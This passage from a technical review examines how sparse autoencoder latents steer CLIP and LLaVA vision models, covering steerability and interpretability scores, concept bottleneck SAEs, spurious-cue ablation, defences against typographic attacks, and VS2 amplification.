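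Joseph and colleagues applied the score to an SAE on layer 11, the last layer of CLIP's ViT-B/32 encoder. They sampled 12,000 of its 49,152 latents to save computation and clamped each to 150, the strength beyond which nothing further changed. Of the sampled latents, 1,322 (11%) scored above 0.10. About 100 (less than 1%) steered almost all the probability to a single word, as the "dragon" latent does. If the sample is typical, the whole SAE has roughly 5,400 latents above the threshold and 400 that steer to one word. Across the deeper layers, they found that 10% to 15% of latents score above the threshold.

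A threshold of 0.10 is fairly lenient. A latent can reach it with the probability split evenly among ten words, or with one word at 0.32 and the rest spread thinly over the vocabulary. The top 100 or so latents are closer to what most people would mean by steering towards a concept.

The share of latents that count as steerable can vary widely with the definition. In language models, *Look Before You Steer* (2026) counts a latent as steerable if the output reaches a set threshold at some strength in the range tested. 88 of 100 latents passed in Gemma 2 2B, and all 300 passed in Llama 3.1 8B. The latents that failed in the Gemma models still changed the output, but needed a stronger edit to reach the threshold. These numbers are for different models and different behaviour, so they don't contradict the 11% for CLIP.

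### What the vocabulary score leaves out

The score does not depend on what the words mean. A latent that splits its probability between "carrot" and "organization" scores 0.5, and so does one that splits it between "couch" and "sofa", even though the second steers towards a single concept. Joseph and colleagues use the carrot example to point out this limitation. Their "tree" and "apache" latents have similar scores. The tree latent raises the probability of words for trees, while the apache latent spreads probability over words related to helicopters, such as "aircraft", "aviation" and "rescue".

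To take account of meaning, they suggest a second measure,

$$D_j=\sum_{v\in\mathcal{V}}P(v\mid j)\,\lVert t_v-\mu\rVert_2,$$

where $P(v\mid j)$ is the probability of word $v$ under steering, $t_v$ is its vector and $\mu$ is the average of all the word vectors. They report that it tends to be higher for latents that look as if they represent one concept, and justify it for words spread evenly over a sphere of radius 1. But in that case $\mu$ is close to zero and every word is at a distance of about 1 from it. $D_j$ would then be about 1 whichever words the latent promotes, so any useful differences must come from the words not being evenly spread.

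Comparing the promoted words with each other would be more direct. One could repeatedly draw two words at random according to their steered probabilities and average the cosine similarity of the pairs. If "couch" and "sofa" have a similarity of 0.9, a latent that promotes them equally scores 0.95, since half of the draws pick the same word twice. If "carrot" and "organization" have a similarity of 0.2, a latent that promotes them equally scores 0.6.

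The choice of vocabulary also affects the result. Deleting "sofa" from the list could raise the couch latent's score from 0.5 to almost 1 without any change to the latent. A missing word can lower a score. Joseph and colleagues show a latent whose ten most promoted words include "sand", "desert", "beach", "ground" and "shell". No single word dominates, and they suspect that the right one isn't among the 5,000. A larger vocabulary might contain it, but would also add synonyms that split the probability.

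They give two other possible reasons for a low score. The latent may have no meaningful effect on CLIP's output, or it may only work together with other latents, in which case clamping it alone to 150 produces an activation unlike any that normally occur in the encoder. It's impossible to tell from the score alone which reason applies.

Squaring also removes the sign of each change. If CLIP gives "dog" a probability of 0.5 before the edit and almost 0 afterwards, that adds about 0.25, even if no other word gains much. A latent that only removes the picture's content could therefore pass the threshold. This probably didn't happen often, because 89% of the sampled latents stayed below 0.10 at a very high strength, but counting only increases in probability would rule it out.

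The score also doesn't depend on the images that activate the latent. A latent that responds to photographs of teapots and steers CLIP to "dragon" would get a perfect score. The 11% is therefore the share of latents that push CLIP towards a small set of words, whether or not those words could be predicted from the latent's top images.

### Latents against neurons

The encoder's own neurons can also steer. Joseph and colleagues found that about 10% to 15% of both neurons and latents pass the threshold, and that the best neurons steer as strongly as the best latents. But this encoder has only 768 neurons per layer and the SAE has 64 times as many latents, so many more latents than neurons can steer.

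To see what having more latents than neurons adds, one study took a quarter of each at layer 11 and estimated how many words in a 5,000-word vocabulary steering them could reach. The estimate was about 550 words for the latents and about 50 for the neurons.

| | Neurons | Latents |
|---|---|---|
| Total in the layer | 768 | 49,152 |
| In a 25% sample | 192 | 12,288 |
| Words reached | about 50 | about 550 |
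| Words reached per 100 units | 26 | 4.5 |

The last row follows from the others. The sample of latents is 64 times as large as the sample of neurons but reaches only 11 times as many words, so it reaches fewer words per unit. Many latents presumably promote the same words. The SAE reaches more words overall because it has more units, not because its units have a higher success rate.

The definition of a reached word is unclear. The published formula counts latents whose score exceeds a second, higher threshold, but Joseph and colleagues report the result as a share of the words. If 10% to 15% of the 192 sampled neurons are steerable, or 19 to 29 neurons, reaching 50 words would require some neurons to count for more than one word.

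The comparison also doesn't show whether training the SAE was necessary. A layer with 768 neurons has unlimited possible directions, so an experimenter could test 49,152 random ones, and some would probably push CLIP towards a recognisable word too. Running the same test on equal numbers of random directions and latents would separate the effect of training from the effect of having more directions to try.

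### Comparing LLaVA's answer with the label

Kulkarni and colleagues' steering score takes account of what the latent responds to, because it is the cosine similarity between the latent's CLIP-Dissect label and LLaVA's one-word answer in the white-image test. Their interpretability score is the strength of CLIP-Dissect's best match for the latent.

A latent gets a high steerability score only if its label and LLaVA's answer agree. A latent labelled "dishwasher" that makes LLaVA answer "dishwasher" scores 1. Kulkarni and colleagues also show latents labelled "plant", "file cabinet" and "rubble", which produced "fruit", "fax" and "shadow" respectively. Related words get some credit, unlike in CLIP's vocabulary score. A wrong label can also make successful steering look like a failure. If a latent represents shadows but CLIP-Dissect labels it "rubble", the answer "shadow" is right but still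 scores low.

They applied both scores to all 65,536 latents of an SAE that follows Pach and colleagues' set-up. The labels came from Broden, a collection of images annotated with 1,197 visual concepts, from simple attributes to whole objects. They called a score high if it was above the mean for all latents, so the two scores together divide the latents into four groups.

| Interpretability / steerability | Latents | Share |
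|---|---|---|
| High / high | 12,348 | 18.84% |
| High / low | 13,022 | 19.87% |
| Low / high | 16,403 | 25.03% |
| Low / low | 23,763 | 36.26% |

Kulkarni and colleagues conclude that only about 19% of the latents are both interpretable and steerable. This share is relative because the cut-offs are the mean scores. If every latent's steerability score doubled, the mean would also double and the four percentages would stay the same. An SAE whose latents all worked badly could therefore have the same 19% as one whose latents mostly worked well.

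The mean steerability score in this analysis is only 0.232, while an answer identical to the label scores 1, so a latent can pass the cut-off without LLaVA naming the concept. The percentage of latents for which the answer is the label or a synonym would be more useful to someone who wants to steer.

In their appendix, Kulkarni and colleagues replace the steerability cut-off with 0.173, the average score of the encoder's own neurons. The share of latents that are high on both scores then rises from 18.84% to 29.14%, and the share that are low on both falls from 36.26% to 17.86%. By this standard, almost 73% of the latents steer better than an average neuron, though many only slightly. They still consider 29% low. Either cut-off is reasonable, and the choice between them changes the headline figure by about ten percentage points.

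The 0.232 is also higher than the 0.203 they report for the same SAE in their main experiments. The difference may come from the labels, since the main experiments seem to use a longer list of more specific concepts. If the neurons' 0.173 also comes from that list, comparing it with scores based on Broden overstates how many latents beat the neurons.

### Does a clear label predict good steering?

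Interpretable latents are only slightly more likely to steer well. Of the 25,370 latents with high interpretability, 48.7% also have high steerability, compared with 40.8% of the 40,166 with low interpretability. If the two scores were unrelated, 17.0% of all latents would be high on both, not far from the actual 18.84%.

Kulkarni and colleagues repeated the analysis on LLaVA-MORE, which uses a DINOv2 encoder, and on UnCLIP, which generates a new picture from an image's CLIP representation. For UnCLIP, they measured a latent's steerability by how similar the generated picture was to the 16 images that most activate that latent.

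| | LLaVA-1.5 | LLaVA-MORE | UnCLIP |
|---|---|---|---|
| High on both | 18.84% | 19.82% | 11.88% |
| Steerable, among interpretable latents | 48.7% | 45.9% | 45.0% |
| Steerable, among the rest | 40.8% | 41.8% | 58.1% |

The last two rows follow from the published group sizes. In UnCLIP, the latents with clear labels were less likely to steer well than the others. UnCLIP's steerability score does not depend on the label, but in the LLaVA models a poor label lowers both scores. Some of the small positive relationship in LLaVA may therefore come from how Kulkarni and colleagues measured it.

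*Capacity, Responsiveness and Alignment* (2026) notes the same problem in language models, where directions optimised to detect a concept often differ from those that influence the output. In an SAE, only the reconstruction loss connects what activates a latent to what its decoder vector adds, and LLaVA's language model is not involved in the SAE's training.

Latents that score low on both measures are the hardest to label, but they evidently hold much of the information the SAE needs to reconstruct the image. Although Kulkarni and colleagues describe them as largely inactive, zeroing one in their ablations increased the reconstruction loss by 0.000016 on average, about 11 times as much as zeroing one from the group with clear labels and weak steering. Only four latents in the whole SAE never activated.

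### Concepts without a latent

A large dictionary can still lack the concept someone wants to steer towards. Kulkarni and colleagues ran CLIP-Dissect with five lists of candidate labels and counted how many labels it assigned to at least one latent. The lists from VLG-CBM and DECIDER, two earlier methods for explaining image classifiers, consist of concepts related to ImageNet, which this SAE was trained on.

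| List | Entries | Entries with a latent | Coverage |
|---|---|---|---|
| Broden | 1,197 | 1,153 | 96.3% |
| VLG-CBM | 4,729 | 3,445 | 72.8% |
| 3,000 common English words | 3,000 | 1,857 | 61.9% |
| DECIDER | 7,827 | 4,333 | 55.3% |
| 20,000 common English words | 20,000 | 5,596 | 28.0% |

The results for VLG-CBM and DECIDER are the most troubling, since 27% to 45% of the concepts have no latent even though they concern the SAE's own training images. The 28.0% for common English words is less surprising, because many of these words, such as "although", don't describe anything visible, and an image encoder shouldn't need latents for them. That list still has the highest number of covered entries.

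These counts can be too low or too high. CLIP-Dissect gives each latent one label, so if every relevant latent gets "couch", the word "sofa" counts as missing even though the SAE represents sofas. CLIP-Dissect also labels latents that fit no entry, and 65,536 labels drawn at random would cover nearly all of Broden and about 96% of the 20,000 words. Coverage of 96.3% therefore doesn't prove that the SAE has a good latent for nearly every Broden concept. The lower figures show that the labels cluster heavily, with an average of about 12 latents for each word in use on the longest list.

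The training objective is one likely reason for the gaps. Chatzoudis and colleagues point out that an SAE learns features that help reconstruct the activations, which aren't necessarily the features a particular task needs. A concept that accounts for little of the variation between images may not get a latent. Kulkarni and colleagues suggest that gaps may also arise when a general concept splits into specific ones. For example, an SAE trained on a language model might have separate latents for algebra and geometry but none for mathematics as a whole.

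Making the dictionary larger doesn't clearly solve the problem. In *Evaluating the Interpretability of Sparse Autoencoders with Concept Annotations*, Klotz, Dantas and colleagues (2026) matched latents to attributes that people marked in bird photographs and to object labels in COCO. Untrained SAEs with random weights matched more concepts as they grew, because they offered more candidates. Klotz and colleagues therefore subtract the untrained SAE's score. Coverage counts based on CLIP-Dissect need the same correction.

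They also tested whether the matched latents respond when the concept changes. An image editor produced pairs of pictures that differ in one respect, such as a bird with a solid or a spotted breast, or a street with or without a car. When the edit changes a solid breast to a spotted one, the latents for "spotted" should switch on and those for "solid" should switch off. If the "spotted" latents switched on in 60% of pairs and the "solid" latents switched off in 50%, with no changes in the wrong direction, the score would be 0.6 + 0.5 = 1.1.

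With TopK SAEs on CLIP and the bird photographs, the match with human labels improved up to a width of 2,048 latents, but the response to real changes peaked at a smaller width and then fell sharply. In COCO scenes, the response also declined in the larger TopK SAEs, while Matryoshka SAEs improved up to 2,048 latents before levelling off. Klotz and colleagues recommend moderate sizes. Their largest SAE had 4,096 latents and their data came from two fairly small collections, so we can infer little about the best width for an SAE trained on all of ImageNet. They also changed the images instead of steering the model. Still, the results suggest that the many extra latents behind Joseph and colleagues' wider coverage may have a drawback, if spreading a concept over more latents makes each one less reliable for steering.

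### Adding units for the missing concepts

Kulkarni and colleagues' remedy is to discard weak latents and train new units for concepts that the user specifies. They call the result a concept bottleneck sparse autoencoder (CB-SAE), after concept bottleneck models, which make predictions through a fixed set of concepts that people named in advance.

They start by adding each latent's interpretability and steerability scores together. They keep the 30,000 latents with the highest totals, delete the other 35,536 and freeze the weights of those that remain. Next they take the VLG-CBM list and remove every concept that a retained latent already represents. Each remaining concept gets one unit of its own, with a row in a small concept encoder $E_{\text{cb}}$ and a column in a concept decoder $D_{\text{cb}}$. The new reconstruction is

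$$\hat{v}'=D'_{\text{sae}}\,z'+b+D_{\text{cb}}\,\sigma_{\text{cb}}\bigl(E_{\text{cb}}(v-b)\bigr).$$

Here $z'$ holds the activations of the retained latents, $D'_{\text{sae}}$ holds their decoder vectors, and $\sigma_{\text{cb}}$ keeps the five most active concept units and sets the others to zero.

The finished dictionary has 32,169 units, about 2,169 of them new. The original SAE lacked a latent for only 1,284 concepts, so Kulkarni and colleagues apparently pruned the only latents for almost 900 others and then added replacements.

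Training uses three losses, each with its own optimiser, and alternates between them:

- The reconstruction loss is the squared difference between $\hat{v}'$ and the original activation. It trains both the concept encoder and the concept decoder to make up for what pruning removed.
- The interpretability loss trains only the concept encoder. A separate CLIP model scores each training image against the names of the concepts, and each unit learns to be active on the images where its own concept scores highly. The comparison cubes the values, so the strongest matches count most. No one has to label the images.
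- The steerability loss trains only the concept decoder. It passes the reconstruction $\hat{v}'$ back through the concept encoder and compares the result with the same CLIP scores. If a unit for "mansion" adds something to the activation, the encoder should be able to recognise a mansion in it.

The steerability loss only makes the concept decoder consistent with the concept encoder. Despite its name, it doesn't steer LLaVA or use LLaVA's answers. The same training method therefore works for both LLaVA and image generators, but the loss can't train a unit toward a direction that LLaVA's language model will interpret correctly. Including this loss raised the average steerability score by 2.9%.

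### Where the higher average comes from

On LLaVA-1.5, the CB-SAE's average steerability score was 32% higher than the original SAE's in the unit-vector test, which sets every other latent to zero, and 23% higher on a white image. Kulkarni and colleagues report an average gain of 14.5% across both LLaVA models and UnCLIP, but that figure seems to contain an error. For LLaVA-MORE, the two tests improved by 7.3% and 6.8%, an average of about 7%, but the paper lists 14.0%, which is roughly their sum. Using the average lowers the overall gain to about 12.2%.

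Their separate results for each part of the dictionary show what produced it.

| Units | Interpretability | Steerability, unit vector | Steerability, white image |
|---|---|---|---|
| All original latents | 0.154 | 0.198 | 0.203 |
| Discarded latents | 0.084 | 0.144 | 0.162 |
| Retained latents | 0.238 | 0.263 | 0.252 |
| Added concept units | 0.323 | 0.231 | 0.219 |
| Whole CB-SAE | 0.244 | 0.261 | 0.250 |

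The retained latents alone score 0.263, slightly more than the whole CB-SAE. The added units score 0.231, which lowers the average. All of the increase over the original SAE therefore comes from pruning.

Pruning raises the average steering score by removing weaker latents. It doesn't make any remaining latent steer better. Deleting other latents changes neither the chosen latent's decoder vector nor the SAE's bias, so in the unit-vector test LLaVA receives the same tokens and gives the same answer.

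Kulkarni and colleagues also selected latents partly by how well LLaVA's answers matched their labels, then evaluated them with the same kind of score. Some latents may have passed because of a lucky answer to one prompt on one blank image. Testing the retained latents with different prompts or real photographs would show how much of their advantage remains.

Their results with other pruning rules fit this explanation. All versions in the table below except the original SAE include added concept units. The last column is CLIP's zero-shot ImageNet accuracy when its activations go through the dictionary.

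| Score used for pruning | Interpretability | Steerability, unit vector | ImageNet accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|
| None (original SAE) | 0.154 | 0.198 | 74.07% |
| Interpretability | 0.233 | 0.216 | 73.39% |
| Steerability | 0.167 | 0.288 | 70.99% |
| Both | 0.244 | 0.261 | 73.78% |

Selecting latents for steerability alone produces the highest steerability but hardly improves interpretability. Selecting for interpretability likewise has little effect on steerability, as expected from the weak relationship between the two scores. Kulkarni and colleagues also found that the average of each score rises as they keep fewer latents, which is almost automatic when they keep only the best.

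An experimenter can get the higher average by ranking the latents and ignoring the poor ones. This requires no new training, and the ignored latents remain available for reconstruction.

The added units are useful because they represent concepts that the retained dictionary lacks. They score lower than the retained latents but higher than the original SAE's average. Kulkarni and colleagues note that these concepts are probably harder, since the SAE had already found the easier ones. In their examples, the units for "mansion", "rubber" and "trees" made LLaVA answer with those exact words, but the unit for "heel" produced "foot" and the unit for "canine" produced "computer".

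Another experiment also suggests that training units for named concepts works. When Kulkarni and colleagues left out the SAE and trained a unit for every concept on the list, the average score was 0.238 with the unit vector and 0.232 on a white image. Both are above the original SAE's averages, and no units were selected by their steering results. Someone with a complete list of concepts might therefore do nearly as well without an SAE, but would miss any other concepts the SAE could have discovered.

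The type of SAE also matters. A TopK SAE had a higher white-image score (0.241) than the unpruned Matryoshka SAE (0.203), but 81% of its latents never activated, compared with four latents in the Matryoshka SAE. The higher average is of limited use to someone whose concept may correspond to an inactive latent.

How well a concept steers one model may also be a poor predictor of how well it steers another. The CB-SAEs for LLaVA and UnCLIP share 1,329 added concepts, but the correlation between their steerability scores is only 0.06. The two systems also use different CLIP models, layers and ways of scoring the output, which confounds the comparison.

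## Correcting CLIP's classifications

A steerability score measures how far an edit moves CLIP's output, not whether the output improves. Joseph and colleagues also tested whether editing latents could make CLIP more accurate. They zero-ablated latents for cues that mislead CLIP in three tasks. The cues were hair colour when telling men from women, the background when telling waterbirds from landbirds, and the name of a different object written on the picture when recognising an object.

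### Blond hair and backgrounds

Hair colour and background are spurious cues, which often accompany the right answer without being part of it. A classifier that relies on them does well on typical pictures and badly on exceptions, such as blond men or waterbirds photographed on land. Overall accuracy can hide this if the exceptions are rare. Researchers therefore split the test images into groups by the correct label $y$ and the cue $a$, compute the accuracy in each group, and report the lowest:

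$$\text{worst-group accuracy}=\min_{(y,a)}\ \text{accuracy}(y,a).$$

CelebA has four groups: blond men, other men, blond women and other women. Waterbirds also has four.

Joseph and colleagues found latents for the cue by comparing images with and without it, and used validation images to set the selection threshold. Under a strict rule, they looked for the threshold that gave the best overall and worst-group accuracy together. Under a relaxed rule, they prioritized worst-group accuracy and let accuracy on the other groups fall by up to 4 points. The table shows test accuracy in per cent for the layer and SAE with the best worst-group result.

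| | CelebA, overall | CelebA, worst group | Waterbirds, overall | Waterbirds, worst group |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| No edit | 92.78 | 77.78 | 68.81 | 22.43 |
| Latents, strict rule | 93.61 | 81.11 | 68.99 | 24.61 |
| Latents, relaxed rule | 94.72 | 86.67 | 70.07 | 36.60 |
| Neurons, strict rule | 92.78 | 78.89 | 68.81 | 22.43 |
| Neurons, relaxed rule | 93.47 | 80.56 | 68.81 | 22.43 |
| Random latents, relaxed rule | 92.92 | 78.89 | 68.83 | 22.59 |

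The main table in Joseph and colleagues' paper makes the strict Waterbirds result look better than it is because it combines figures from two different SAEs. It lists an overall accuracy of 71.95% next to a worst-group accuracy of 24.61%, but the SAE that reached 71.95% overall lowered worst-group accuracy to 21.65%.

The strict gains are also small in absolute terms. All the worst-group percentages for CelebA are multiples of 1/180, so the group probably contains 180 photographs. In that case, ablating the blond-hair latents raised the number of correct answers from 140 to 146. If no other answers changed, all six changes would go in the same direction by chance about 3% of the time. If some answers also changed from right to wrong, the evidence is weaker. For Waterbirds, the percentages fit a group of 642 photographs, and the number of correct answers rose from 144 to 158.

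The relaxed rule produced much larger gains, with 16 more correct answers for CelebA and 91 more for Waterbirds. The losses were also smaller than the rule allowed. Overall accuracy rose in both tasks, and in CelebA the other three groups together had a net loss of two correct answers out of about 540 photographs. The strict rule may have been too restrictive.

Waterbirds remains a practical failure even after the best relaxed edit, which raises CLIP's accuracy on the worst group from 22.43% to only 36.6%. Guessing between the two classes would be right half the time. The background evidently affects CLIP's predictions for these images more than the bird does.

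### What the controls rule out

Joseph and colleagues applied the same selection rule to the encoder's own neurons. On CelebA, ablating the selected neurons helped by at most 1.1 points under the strict rule and 2.8 under the relaxed one, compared with 3.3 and 8.9 points for latents. On Waterbirds, ablating them changed nothing in any layer under either rule. This supports the idea that the neurons mix the cue with other information, so the rule yields no set that can be removed without harm.

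Ablating random latents also had very little effect. Under the strict rule, it never changed CelebA's worst-group accuracy. This is a weak control, though, because most latents are already inactive on any given patch. Random latents that are active as often as the selected ones would be a better comparison.

For each layer and task, Joseph and colleagues report the best-performing SAE out of up to five for CelebA and three for Waterbirds. Picking the best of several results on the same test images tends to overstate the gain.

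The choice of SAE made little difference in the strict CelebA test. At layer 7, all five SAEs raised worst-group accuracy to either 80.56% or 81.11%, a difference of one photograph. Results varied more in the relaxed test, where the four SAEs tested at layer 9 reached between 79.44% and 86.67%.

On Waterbirds, the improvement depends entirely on the choice. Under the strict rule, only the ReLU SAE trained on ImageNet raised worst-group accuracy, and only in five of the 12 layers. The SAE trained on Waterbirds didn't change either accuracy in any layer. Training on the task's own images evidently doesn't guarantee a latent that separates the background from the bird.

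### Words written on the picture

CLIP can read words in images. If someone writes "tiger" across a photograph of something else, CLIP may classify the photograph as a tiger. Goh and colleagues described this typographic attack in 2021. An attacker can carry it out with pen and paper, without access to the model.

To find the latents responsible, Joseph and colleagues added a misleading word to every image in a copy of ImageNet-100, a 100-class subset of ImageNet. Using an SAE on the encoder's last layer, they kept the latents whose mean activation was more than 1 higher on the altered images than on the originals.

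They then added latents with similar decoder vectors. If $M$ is the set already selected, latent $j$ joins it when

$$\max_{m\in M}\ \cos(w_j,w_m)>0.2.$$

A cosine similarity of 0.2 corresponds to an angle of about 78 degrees, so the vectors can still point in different directions. But in 768 dimensions, the similarity of two random vectors is typically within 0.04 of zero, so 0.2 is well above chance. The final set had 495 of the 49,152 latents, about 1%. Ablating them lowered accuracy on ordinary ImageNet images by 0.7 points.

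The main rival defence does not change the image encoder. *Defense-Prefix for Preventing Typographic Attacks on CLIP* (Azuma and Matsui, 2023) trains one extra token that goes before the class name in CLIP's text prompt. An additional loss keeps the class names close to their original meanings. Average accuracy on ten ordinary datasets fell from 61.55% to 55.43% without this loss, but only to 60.91% with it. On ImageNet, accuracy rose slightly, from 62.02% to 62.48%.

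Joseph and colleagues compared the two defences on three collections of attacked photographs. The figures are the share of objects that CLIP recognised correctly.

| Defence | RTA-100 | PAINT | Disentangling |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 0.66 | 0.63 | 0.54 |
| Defense-Prefix | 0.73 | 0.66 | 0.83 |
| Ablating latents | 0.72 | 0.67 | 0.79 |
| Both | 0.73 | 0.67 | 0.88 |

Used alone, the method of Joseph and colleagues beats Defense-Prefix only on PAINT, by 0.67 to 0.66, and trails it on the other two sets, although they describe it as state of the art. The lead on PAINT may come from a single image, since the accuracies that *Dyslexify* (Hufe, Venhoff and colleagues, 2025) reports for PAINT are all multiples of 1/110, which suggests that the set has only 110 images.

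The claim fits the combination better, because the combination equals or beats each defence on all three sets. The two are easy to combine because one changes the text encoder's input and the other changes the image encoder. The only clear gain over the better single defence is on Disentangling, where accuracy rose from 0.83 to 0.88, or about nine of the set's 180 images. Ablating latents therefore seems to counter some of the misleading text that the prefix doesn't deal with.

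### Editing attention heads instead

Hufe and colleagues' defence removes the text earlier, at the point where it enters the CLS token. Each attention layer of a vision transformer has several heads. Each head weights the other tokens separately and adds information from them to the token being updated. Hufe and colleagues tested how accurately a linear classifier could identify the written word from the CLS token at each layer. Accuracy was low in the early layers, rose sharply in the second half of the network, and exceeded 99% at the end. Information about the object built up gradually.

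To find the attention heads that carry information about text, Dyslexify adds words to the bottom of 10,000 photographs and measures how much of each head's attention from the CLS token to the patches falls on the words. It then tests the heads from the highest score down, adding each one to the set if switching it off improves accuracy on attacked images. The search stops if accuracy on clean ImageNet-100 images would fall by a full percentage point, or after ten heads in a row fail to help. The final sets contained at most 10.1% of a model's heads. Dyslexify sets these heads' contributions to the CLS token to zero.

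On the larger ViT-L encoder, Dyslexify scored higher than Defense-Prefix on RTA-100 (71.0% to 62.2%) and PAINT (76.4% to 71.8%), but lower on Disentangling (60.6% to 82.8%). Hufe and colleagues also tested a CLIP model for diagnosing skin cancer. Typographic attacks reduced its accuracy by up to 22%, and their defence recovered much of the loss.

Liu, Ye and colleagues (2026), in *Label-Free Localization and Test-Time Suppression of CLIP's Typographic Circuits*, use a sparse dictionary to choose the heads. Their dictionary encodes each head's output separately, so every latent belongs to one head. They then score the latents in two ways:

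- The Clarity Score is the average similarity, according to CLIP, between the images that most activate a latent. A latent for cats gets a high score because its images look alike. A latent for text gets a low one because its images may have nothing in common except some writing.
- The Text Attribution Score measures how much the patches containing text contribute to a latent. If $A_{\text{text}}$ is the average contribution of those patches and $A_{\text{other}}$ that of the rest, the normalised score is $A_{\text{text}}/(A_{\text{text}}+A_{\text{other}})$.

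Averaging either score over a head's latents gives a score for the head. With the Clarity Score, Liu and colleagues select heads that score more than one standard deviation below their layer's mean, which requires no labelled images. They then edit the attention in these heads, rather than the latents, so that the CLS token attends only to itself, not to the patches.

The table gives accuracy in per cent, averaged over five CLIP encoders from ViT-B/16 upwards. The clean images are from ImageNet-100.

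| Defence | Clean images | RTA-100 | PAINT | Disentangling |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 81.5 | 55.1 | 55.1 | 45.6 |
| Defense-Prefix | 81.4 | 63.6 | 67.8 | 67.8 |
| Dyslexify, in Liu and colleagues' comparison | 81.3 | 66.1 | 70.9 | 63.7 |
| Dyslexify, as first published | 81.0 | 68.5 | 72.2 | 70.7 |
| Heads chosen by Clarity Score | 80.5 | 69.9 | 70.9 | 82.4 |
| Heads chosen by text attribution | 81.1 | 70.8 | 71.6 | 75.8 |

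Both of Liu and colleagues' methods beat Defense-Prefix on all three attacked sets. They also beat Dyslexify on RTA-100 and Disentangling, but not on PAINT when compared with Hufe and colleagues' published results, which relied on more data.

Switching heads off lowers accuracy on clean images by at most one point on average, but by 2.9 points on the largest encoder. To reduce this loss, Liu and colleagues switch a head off only when its contribution to the CLS token is unusually large compared with its contribution on clean images. This cut the loss on the largest encoder to 0.4 points. It also weakened the protection somewhat, as average accuracy on Disentangling fell from 82.4% to 76.8% for heads chosen by Clarity Score.

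The best available comparison between these defences and ablating latents is indirect, because Liu and colleagues left out Joseph and colleagues' method over problems with code availability. Ablating latents scored 1 point lower than Defense-Prefix on RTA-100, 1 point higher on PAINT and 4 points lower on Disentangling. Selecting heads by text attribution scored higher than Defense-Prefix on all three, by 7.2, 3.8 and 8.0 points respectively. This suggests that attention heads are a better target than latents, but the encoders differ, and Joseph and colleagues used a small one.

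Liu and colleagues suggest that steering with an SAE levels off at about the performance of Defense-Prefix, but one experiment on the last layer of one encoder can't establish that. Ablating latents a few layers earlier might work better, because by the last layer the text has already mixed with everything else in the CLS token.

All of these edits make CLIP worse at reading, which is a problem if the text in an image matters. Editing attention heads in this way may also do little for a LLaVA-style model. Hufe and colleagues point out that Dyslexify protects the CLS token, while such a model uses the patch tokens, which still contain information about the text.

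### Amplifying what is already active

Removing a misleading cue requires knowing what the cue is and having images with and without it. Chatzoudis and colleagues' amplification method, which kept CLIP's original token and raised CLIP's accuracy, requires neither. The method, called Visual Sparse Steering (VS2), strengthens whichever latents are already active in the image rather than looking for a particular concept.

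For a CLS token $h$ with latent activations $z$ and an SAE decoder $D$, the edit is

$$h'=h+\lambda\,\bigl[D(\gamma z)-D(z)\bigr]=h+\lambda(\gamma-1)\sum_i z_i w_i.$$

This moves the token away from the SAE's bias, which is close to the average activation. Suppose the bias is (1, 1), the token is (2, 1) and the SAE reconstructs the token perfectly. With $\lambda=2$ and $\gamma=1.5$, VS2 adds the full difference between the token and the bias, (1, 0), giving (3, 1). Rescaling to the original length gives about (2.12, 0.71), which has turned away from the direction of the average. What distinguishes this image from most others in the dataset now counts for more, relative to what they share.

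Chatzoudis and colleagues evaluated VS2 on nine datasets with the ViT-B/32 encoder. They first trained a separate SAE on each dataset's unlabelled training images, then trained one shared SAE on CIFAR-100, CUB-200 and Tiny-ImageNet combined. The table gives accuracy in per cent.

| Dataset | No steering | VS2, own SAE | VS2, shared SAE |
|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-100 | 61.07 | 64.52 | 64.63 |
| CUB-200 (birds) | 51.76 | 52.69 | 48.81 |
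| Tiny-ImageNet | 56.64 | 58.14 | 59.73 |
| Aircraft | 24.87 | 27.69 | 18.57 |
| Food101 | 80.72 | 81.20 | 81.06 |
| Flower102 | 63.70 | 64.81 | 64.11 |
| Caltech101 (objects) | 78.53 | 80.95 | 79.72 |
| SUN (scenes) | 51.79 | 54.80 | 45.78 |
| EuroSAT (satellite images) | 31.61 | 34.65 | 30.76 |

When each dataset had its own SAE, CLIP's accuracy improved on all of them, by 0.48 to 3.45 points. Accuracy on CIFAR-100, CUB-200 and Tiny-ImageNet also improved with two larger encoders, by up to 4.12 points with ViT-B/16 and up to 1.76 with ViT-L/14.

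The improvement was much larger for some classes that CLIP tends to confuse with similar ones. In CIFAR-100, accuracy rose from 55% to 80% on tractors, which CLIP often misclassified as lawn mowers, and from 35% to 58% on forests. These are among the five biggest gains out of 100 classes, and accuracy fell on some other classes.

VS2 adds less than 0.1% to CLIP's computation. Test-time prompt tuning (TPT), which adjusts the text prompt separately for each image, takes about 16.6 times as much computation as plain CLIP. VS2 was slightly more accurate than TPT on CIFAR-100 and CUB-200, but less accurate on Tiny-ImageNet (58.14% against 62.77%).

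These experiments don't show how much the SAE contributes. If it reconstructed every token perfectly, VS2 would only add a multiple of $h-b$, which one can calculate from the average activation without training an SAE. Chatzoudis and colleagues don't test this simpler edit. Their SAEs reconstruct tokens imperfectly, so the two edits differ, and comparing them would show whether choosing the active latents matters.

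### Choosing which latents to amplify

VS2 amplifies all active latents by the same factor, although some may represent the background or lighting. Chatzoudis and colleagues built a selective version, VS2++, to find out how much this reduces accuracy. They present it as a way to measure the possible gain, not as a method ready for use.

For each test image, VS2++ uses DINOv2 to retrieve the 50 most similar images from the dataset's training set. CLIP assigns a label to each of these neighbours. Those with the most common label form the positive group, and the rest form the negative group. If $\bar z^{+}$ and $\bar z^{-}$ are the average latent activations in the two groups, the steering vector is

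$$(\gamma-1)\sum_i(\bar z_i^{+}-\bar z_i^{-})\,w_i.$$

If most of the neighbours are tigers and a few are lions, latents for stripes are active mainly in the positive group, so the vector adds their direction. Latents for orange fur are active in both groups and largely cancel.

The table shows accuracy in per cent, first for ViT-B/32, then for ViT-B/16. One version uses the neighbours' true labels instead of CLIP's. The last row shows the result of the same comparison between groups on CLIP's vectors, without an SAE.

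| | CIFAR-100 | CUB-200 | Tiny-ImageNet |
|---|---|---|---|
| No steering | 61.07 / 63.96 | 51.76 / 55.06 | 56.64 / 61.08 |
| VS2 | 64.52 / 68.08 | 52.69 / 56.14 | 58.14 / 62.92 |
| VS2++, CLIP's labels | 77.11 / 79.14 | 52.81 / 57.02 | 72.12 / 76.92 |
| VS2++, true labels | 81.95 / 85.40 | 58.84 / 61.91 | 73.27 / 81.55 |
| No SAE, CLIP's labels | 77.22 / 78.97 | 47.89 / 53.95 | 74.06 / 76.79 |

VS2++ gained about 15 to 16 points on CIFAR-100 and Tiny-ImageNet, even with CLIP's own labels. Chatzoudis and colleagues conclude that the dictionary already contains useful latents and that the difficulty is selecting them.

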